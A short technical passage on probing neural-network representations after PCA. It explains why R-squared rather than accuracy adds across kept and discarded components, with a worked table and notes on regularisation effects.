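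Accuracies on the kept and discarded components do not add up in a simple way, so we work with R-squared instead. If we code the two labels as 0 and 1 and fit them by least squares, the R-squared of the kept components plus that of the discarded components equals the R-squared of the whole layer. If the classes are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve, we can convert each R-squared into an accuracy. The table assumes a layer with a total separation of 4, which gives an R-squared of 0.8 and an accuracy of 98 percent.

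| R-squared, kept | R-squared, discarded | Accuracy, kept | Accuracy, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 89% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 79% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 89% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 50% | 98% |

In the middle row, a probe on either set of components alone reaches only 79 percent, but a probe on both reaches 98. Even in the layer where a probe on the discarded components reaches only 69 percent, dropping them lowers accuracy by 9 points.

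A probe can score low on the discarded components even when they contain information about the concept. There are usually thousands of these components, and a probe needs many examples to set that many weights. A penalty on large weights can also keep the probe from using information in low-variance components. Whitening the discarded components, or choosing a separate penalty for them, reduces this problem.

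If the discarded components predict the label well, the concept is not confined to the components PCA kept, even if compression improved the probe's test score.
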